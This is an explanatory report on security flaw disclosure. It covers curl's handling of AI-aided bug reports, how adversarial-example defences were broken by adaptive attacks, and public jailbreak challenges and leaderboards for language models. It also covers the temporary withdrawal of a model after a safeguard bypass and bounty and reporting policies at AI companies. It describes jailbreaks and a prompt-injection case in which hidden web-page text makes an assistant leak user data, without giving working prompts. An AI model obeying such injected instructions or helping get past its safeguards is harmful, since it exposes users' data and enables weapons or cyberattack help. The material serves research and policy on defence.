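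By then, however, good reports had largely replaced the false ones at curl. In May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was "way higher than ever before", according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). In October, Stenberg called AI-aided reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy" in *ignore the slop* (2026). He was happiest with Aisle, a security company whose engineers check what their AI tools find. They had discovered 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else, and had contributed several dozen changes to curl's code, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026).

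Money may explain some of the difference between Google's experience and Stenberg's. Since curl no longer pays for bug reports, nobody gains by sending it a hundred guesses in the hope of a reward. But AI models were also improving when curl ended its bounty, so its experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

An accurate report can also describe a bug that no attacker could use. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service modelled on OSS-Fuzz, which a curl maintainer had asked to join (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers soon judged 25 of them, accepting six, all of low severity, and deciding that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Those reports had not gone through human review,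 so the result doesn't directly contradict the 94.2%, but it does show how much checking can fall to the recipient.

Good reports are more tiring than bad ones in one respect, because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. Throughout July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from paying customers, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, suspended its security work from 17 September to 6 October, as Gascón (2026) described in *Newsletter #017*. Neither organization had to deal with an emergency.

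A few quiet weeks are weak evidence that a project can safely ignore reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the break. That autumn, curl brought forward its next release because of a single report. The flaw was only the third that the project had rated high since 2021, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

### Whether to keep flaws secret

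Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, a period when only the finder and the maintainers know about a flaw. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley told the oss-security list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to drop embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree.

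A vendor, ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, objected that it had seen little evidence of duplicate reports. It also argued that publishing a flaw early helps attackers and puts more pressure on the maintainers. Bachmeyer (2026), in the same discussion, answered that secrecy has costs of its own, which can delay the patch. If another honest researcher finds the flaw, the maintainers get a duplicate report. If a criminal finds it, attacks begin while the maintainers are still carefully keeping the secret. (Bachmeyer also suspected that he was arguing with a machine.)

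The dispute depends on the chance that an attacker independently finds the same flaw, which Rescorla called *p* in 2004. If that chance is 0.1% a day, it comes to about 9% over 90 days, and an embargo protects users fairly well. If cheap tools raise it to 1% a day, it comes to about 60% over 90 days, and a 30-day embargo reduces that to 26%. But if the patch still takes 90 days, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker 60 days before users can fix it. A shorter embargo therefore helps only if it leads to an earlier patch or if the warning lets users protect themselves in some other way.

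Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, Aisle found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic sees more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figure.

Anthropic has changed its disclosure deadlines because of that trend. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The company argues that models can now help to write patches. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of findings, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension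 for maintainers who are making progress. Only 12% of the flaws it had reported were patched by November, so many projects may need the extension.

Curl chose a different compromise, and since 26 October it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent submissions were below the threshold for private handling. Disclosing a minor flaw gives attackers little and lets outsiders help the maintainers assess it.

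### Accepting reports without repairing flaws

Suppose a project's maintainers can deal with five reports a week. If AI tools raise the number they receive from five to fifteen, 520 reports will be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait two years for its turn. The extra reports could still make users safer if the maintainers dealt with the most serious ones first, but that is difficult when the finder rates nearly everything as serious.

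A company in this position can look very open to outside testing by publishing an address for reports, thanking every researcher and even paying a bounty. Customers would feel safer, but the address is security theatre if the company can't repair what people report.

Katie Moussouris has made this argument for years. When the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered every federal agency in 2020 to open a channel for vulnerability reports, she compared it to advertising a great-uncle's barbecue without first building him a kitchen, which gets customers "half-baked mitigations, very slowly". In Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), she applied the point to Glasswing and argued that finding bugs was never the hardest part. Her company sells help with the other parts, but the dashboard and curl's experience support her argument.

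According to Stenberg's slides, he can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly, but deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability at all takes hours or days. An AI tool that writes patches therefore saves him less time than one that could reliably make that decision.

Moussouris described a second bottleneck, getting patches to users. She cited Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from roughly 5% in 2023, and that most of these breaches used flaws that already had patches. Stenberg met the same problem when a large American power company asked him to update an old copy of curl's code that a scanner had found on its Windows computers. He couldn't, because thousands of applications install their own copies, and only an application's maker can safely replace its copy.

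Companies that repair their own software have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, businesses used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, and Stenberg has asked the companies that rely on it to pay for more developers. During the break in July, when only paying customers could get help with a vulnerability, no new customers signed up.

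## Defences for AI models under adaptive attack, 2017–2026

When curl's maintainers understand a flaw, they can usually remove it by changing a few lines of code. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is harder to repair. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can rarely find the few that cause a particular mistake. Researchers have instead tried to train models differently or to put filters around them. Many of these defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against old attacks.

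### Small changes that fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In a typical experiment, the attacker may change each colour value in each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 256.

Attackers usually find such a picture by calculating a gradient, which shows for every pixel whether a little more or less brightness would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Their program nudges all the pixels in the direction the gradient indicates, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

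A defence can stop this attack without making the classifier any more reliable. If somebody cuts the hillside into flat terraces, the hiker feels no slope and stops, but the valley is still there. A defence called thermometer encoding did this by turning each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off switches, like the marks that the liquid has passed on a thermometer. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no switch, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The classifier still got 50% of the pictures right under an attack that the inventors had designed for the stepped version. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, calculated the slope as if the terraces were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to zero.

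### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues took from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine turned out to depend on hiding the gradient. The re-test broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, with an attack that worked 45% of the time. (One of the six was a way of detecting altered pictures, and its inventors said they had not meant it as a defence.)

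The two defences that held had been presented with more modest claims. One was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures until it learns to label them correctly. It got 47% of attacked pictures right. The other got 15% right, under a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change. Those scores are poor, but they accurately described the protection a customer would get. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had seemed to raise the score to 80%, but under the new attack the combination scored 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

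Some of the original tests had left out stronger attacks. One group defended its classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture, and dismissed an attack that averaged over many random changes as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. They also listed signs of a faulty test. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

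An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Hardly any papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. These tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen recent defences and weakened every one, leaving most no better than a classifier with no defence.

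Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many inventors had tested their defence with an "adaptive" attack that had broken someone else's, without adapting it to their own. The team suspected that this was partly because earlier papers described only the attack that finally worked, not how researchers had found it. Incentives probably mattered too, since a researcher who breaks her own defence can no longer publish it as a success. The team chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but it reported on every one it chose. It also contacted the inventors before publishing. All but one group replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

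### What counts as a fair test

The standard that came out of this work resembles Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers. Defenders should assume that the attacker knows everything except what they can realistically keep secret. Athalye and colleagues asked inventors of defences to do the following.

1. **State the threat model.** The paper should say what the attacker knows and may change. It should not limit the attacker's computing power artificially.
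2. **Make a claim that can fail.** An example is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and may change each colour value by at most 8 steps.
3. **Publish the defence.** Ideally this includes the code and the trained model. For four of the nine defences in 2018, complete code was available. By 2020 all thirteen groups had released theirs or supplied it on request.
4. **Attack the finished version with full knowledge of it.** Anyone who changes the defence afterwards has to attack it again.

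They also wanted inventors of defences to combine the results of different attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 pictures out of 100 and another fools it on 40 others. Either attack alone leaves the classifier with an accuracy of 60%, but a real attacker can try both, which lowers it to 20%.

Even a test that meets this standard can only refute a claim of security, for the reason Herley gave. Some defences come with a mathematical proof instead, and Athalye and colleagues left two of these out of their study.

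### Public challenges to language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have safeguards meant to stop them from helping with things like weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most published defences for language models, like the image defences, failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Companies keep much of their safeguards secret, so most outsiders can't test them with full knowledge of how they work.

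In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long public competition to make AI agents break their rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies sponsored it, and AISI helped to judge the entries. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for a share of $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

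That is a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts. If each one had an independent 3.4% chance, the odds of at least one success in 20 tries would be about even. The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all their rules within 10 to 100 tries. These were old attacks, so the models failed even the easier kind of test that the image defences had passed.

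Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for forbidden content. Before the public saw them, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found one method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A filter that refuses everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without the rate of false alarms. The revised version raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

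Anthropic then opened the revised version to everyone for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes only on the third day, so part of the system's initial resistance may reflect participants' lack of motivation.

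The public result doesn't show that the revised system was weaker than the prototype. If people find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 44% chance that they will find none in 3,000 hours. The challenge also didn't closely resemble a real attack. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner lacks. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate anyone who repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker could take longer than a week.

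Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that the earlier bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The public challenge partly supports his view, since all 339 participants passed the first level, although that may only mean that Anthropic didn't count people who failed it. Definitions of success still vary, and in tests of the system's successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted an answer as a success if it got at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards.

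### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Even if every system eventually fails, testers can measure how long it takes to break. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological weapons. For another model, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

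This compares only two models, so it can't establish a trend. Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In data from the Gray Swan competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concluded that security depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

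So the effort needed for an attack rose most in the area where companies and outside testers had worked hardest. Testing probably explains some of the increase, because AISI reports the weaknesses it finds and companies fix them. But companies that invite testers also tend to spend more on defences. Biological weapons may also be an easier subject to guard, since blocking a topic with few harmless uses annoys fewer customers.

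Whether seven hours is a worthwhile obstacle depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues refused to count an attacker's extra time as security, because an attack on an image classifier that takes ten seconds instead of one still works. Their attacker has a copy of the classifier. Somebody attacking a chatbot has to keep sending requests to a company that may notice and close the account, and the company has more opportunity to do so in seven hours than in 10 minutes. An attacker running an open-weight model faces no such company. Expert hours may also be a temporary measure of security, since UK AISI announced an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems in February 2026.

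An attacker can also choose which model to attack. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models by combining publicly known techniques into new attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

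| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The low figures are more informative than the zeros. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, so this was not an adaptive test by the standard of 2018. Failing it is strong evidence of weakness, especially since other companies already use defences that would have helped. Passing it shows much less, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the test as a floor and "not a clean bill of health". Even for random combinations, finding no successful attack in 1,000 is compatible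 with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 might work.

Newer models were not always safer. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. For an attacker who needs only one capable model, only the lowest price in the table matters. The strong defences on two of the models still make a difference if those models can do things the others can't.

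### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company at present.

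Three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

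Anthropic considered this a minor bypass. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit code. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Outside testing had led to a repair in under three weeks, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. At the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

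The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a model, and the industry had no agreed scale. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, but Anthropic made that comparison itself. Companies that sell AI models would also help decide how serious their own models' flaws are, much as Microsoft once rated the severity of flaws in Windows.

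## Outside testing and flaw reporting at AI companies, 2023–2026

When researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government acted within days. Independent researchers who find a flaw in an AI model rarely get that kind of response, and some can't find anyone at the company to report it to. Companies more often point the public to red teaming they organised themselves.

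### Whether AI red teaming is theatre

Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and a US executive order on AI later mentioned the practice eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined what people were calling red teaming.

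They examined six exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. Microsoft had tested Bing Chat, OpenAI had tested GPT-4, DeepMind had tested a model called Gopher, and Anthropic had tested two versions of Claude. At DEF CON, visitors attacked models from several companies. The exercises had little in common:

- **Testers.** Some companies picked experts in fields such as national security or medicine. Others used paid crowdworkers, conference visitors or language models.
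- **Time.** Two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and each visitor could do only one.
- **Aim.** One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful".
- **Publication.** Examples of bad behaviour became public in three cases. One of the three released all 38,961 of its attacks.

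Testers with little time and a vague aim kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, and may not have tried the harder ones. A large number of attacks can therefore cover only a few kinds of harm.

Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic tests seem to have missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that a company's own staff would never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it lack the power to block one. The absence of withheld models is less damning than it sounds, because a company may repair a problem before release. A company that shelves a model after a bad test will also probably not publish a report on it, so a search for reports would miss such cases. A more worrying finding is that companies often gave no details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether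 the repairs had worked.

Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming was useful and allowed that companies may do it well in private. In their view, offering it as the answer to every regulator's worry about AI "verges on security theater", a narrower criticism than the paper's subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest.

They listed questions to make an exercise more informative. Before it starts, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what threat model they are using and how much risk they would accept. They should also say whether the testers' time, computing power and access match a real attacker's. Afterwards, they should say who will see the results, who has to make the repairs and how anyone will check them. The question about acceptable risk may matter most, because without an answer a company can present a long list of flaws as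 proof of thorough testing or a short one as proof that the model is safe.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI companies' red-teaming exercises are too narrow. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to question a whole plan, but AI companies mostly use it to look for technical flaws in a model. A hospital's chatbot could refuse every forbidden request and still hurt patients if the staff trust its advice on doses without checking.

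### The proposal for a safe harbour

The L0pht could attack Windows on its own computers, but somebody testing ChatGPT or Claude needs an account that the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The terms were meant to deter misuse, but a tester has to make many of the same requests as a criminal. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

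The paper proposed that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbour, like those some software companies already offered, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The legal commitment would do little by itself, because a company can end a research project by closing the researcher's account.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or non-profits vouch for accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. But vouching favours people with connections, a problem they had criticised in companies' existing access programmes, and researchers can appeal only after a suspension has stopped their work.

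The evidence that fear was holding back research came mainly from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder attacks or showing their findings only to friends. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies on laws affecting security research, cited the many people who had signed another letter about the lack of legal protection. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but they don't measure how much research was lost.

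### The Copyright Office's decision

The letter was part of a campaign for a new exception to the DMCA, the law on digital locks. The law already had an exception for security research, and campaigners wanted another for "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as testing whether a model will produce biased or sexually explicit material. A biased answer is not obviously a security flaw, so the Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith security researchers may not cover trustworthiness research either.

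In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI researchers from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but thought the researchers' difficulties arose from "third-party control of online platforms", not from the law. The Office also found too little evidence that the law deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

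In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy still welcomed the Office's clarification that common techniques for testing AI do not break this law. The decision removed some legal uncertainty, but it did not help a researcher whose account a company had closed.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exception except one on repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. The exception for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The first comments on proposals for new or wider exceptions are due on 7 December 2026.

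### How a flaw report would travel

In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw in an AI model usually keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. Longpre spoke for a group of researchers from universities, industry and civil society who wanted AI to have what software already had, including a standard report, legal protection, rewards, and someone to pass each report to everyone who needs it. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, describes the group's plan to try out a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass on the reports.

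*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. AI companies said that to reproduce a flaw, they need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms did not ask for all of this.

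The team built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI. Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that makes three companies' chatbots help with a cyberattack. She would use the tool as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes to the last question, the tool directs her to the proper authorities and accepts no report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
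2. She describes the flaw and the systems it affects. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. It also shows her the companies' own policies, so that she can say which rule the model broke.
3. The tool turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and tell nobody, since the tool keeps no copy.
4. If she decides to send it, the tool suggests recipients, such as the three companies, public databases of AI incidents and the CERT Coordination Center.
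5. Specialists at CERT review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public label for a vulnerability, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

This was still mostly a plan when the tool came out. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that reports were reaching only the few organisations that had agreed to take them. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Curl's maintainers could barely keep up with reports sent only to them, and the tool could increase the burden on recipients by sending a worthless report to a dozen organisations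 at once.

### What companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, but only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

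| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Getting at data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Doing things without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks the model's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily a refusal. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. Still, companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that could hurt them or their customers, and were much less willing to accept reports of flaws that let a customer misuse the model. Google's reason was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument is reasonable if the model tells a rude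 joke but poor if it explains how to make a weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. Varian had described the same problem with insecure home computers.

About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a legal safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

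### The terms in 2026

OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems in March 2026, mainly covering AI agents. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make an AI assistant leak its user's private data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). This rule lets the company avoid investigating chance failures, but it also excludes some serious flaws. If 1,000 people's assistants read a page whose attack works 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 assistants.

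That bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application and an NDA.

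These agreements have no obvious end. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Anthropic's participants need permission to discuss even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn another whose model has the same flaw. Both have an interest in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of the companies.

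Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of the government's intervention over Fable 5, not because cyberattacks are a graver risk than biological weapons. The timing fits their explanation, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two risks differently, because a jailbreak that extracts instructions for biological weapons is more dangerous to publish than one that finds bugs other models can also find.

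Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. A user who clicks "thumbs down" can label an answer unsafe but gets no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

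He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. If a company writes down a risk, that record could later help someone prove negligence. This gives companies a real incentive to stay silent, but one unanswered email isn't enough to show whether a company feared a lawsuit or lacked the staff to reply.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Most of these proposals copy the institutions of software security. Those institutions assume that everyone can recognise a flaw and that the maker can remove it, but neither is certain with an AI model.

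It is harder to say when a chatbot has gone wrong than when a program has, for example, shown one customer another customer's bank balance. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour under study was harmful. In 69, the harm was open to dispute, as with hate speech or the answer to "how to build a bomb?", which can be found in an encyclopaedia. Only 19 dealt purely with harms that the team thought nobody would defend, such as leaking private information. Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

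But the difficulty does not apply to every flaw. As the table of policies shows, companies readily accept reports of attacks on an AI model that give somebody access to data or powers they should not have, since such access is a security failure whatever caused it. For disputed behaviour, a company can publish its own specification of what the model must refuse and how the company grades failures. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks would be a start, although so far it covers only cyberattacks.

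Fixing flaws is a harder problem. OpenAI has argued that model safety issues don't suit bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's quick response to Amazon's report on Fable 5 supports them. But Anthropic's new classifier only blocks requests and doesn't remove whatever caused the model to answer them, so a differently worded attack may get through.

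Behaviour that a company has suppressed in a model may also reappear when the company retrains or replaces it, and in the Gray Swan competition old attacks worked on models that had not taken part. Programmers keep a test for every bug they have fixed, in case a later change undoes the patch, and AI companies can keep old jailbreaks for the same purpose. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether a flaw has been fixed in a chatbot than in ordinary software. Anyone can run an exploit against a patched copy of Windows, but a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and its maker can change the model without notice.

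AI companies that run models on their own servers can deploy fixes more easily than software makers can. Adding a filter can protect every user immediately, whereas Microsoft's patch against the Slammer worm didn't protect customers until they installed it. Makers of open-weight models don't have this advantage, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Flaws that affect several makers also predate AI. Spectre and Meltdown affected processors from several companies, and CERT has passed reports between competing makers for decades. With AI, the main obstacle to sharing reports is secrecy. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with their competitors, even when the same attack would probably work on both companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange such information through the Frontier Model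 Forum, an industry body, but the public can't see how much they share.

Software exploits and jailbreaks differ most in what happens after publication. A software exploit is of little use once customers have installed the patch. A jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, and if it has already produced instructions for a weapon, fixing the chatbot later doesn't make those instructions harmless. Publishing the worst jailbreaks in working form, as the L0pht did with software exploits, would therefore be reckless.

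### Disclosure without the recipe

One answer is to disclose in stages. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover the exact prompts and the harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies immediately.

They also want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks year-round from people whose identity it has checked. It would grade each one on a common scale, with help from outside specialists, and warn every affected company at the same time. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Because AI companies would pay for the rewards, the clearing house could become as timid as the laboratories that certified software under the Common Criteria. Companies could not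 choose a more lenient one, but they could threaten to withdraw their money.

A researcher can also announce that a flaw exists and keep the method secret, as Project Zero does in its early notices. For a jailbreak, the announcement might name the model, the type of request and the share of attempts that succeeded. A customer choosing between two models needs to know how easily each can be jailbroken, which doesn't require seeing the prompt.

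When someone announces a flaw without giving details, as Ferguson did with the Intel flaw, nobody can check the claim. A clearing house could settle a dispute over a jailbreak by reproducing it privately.

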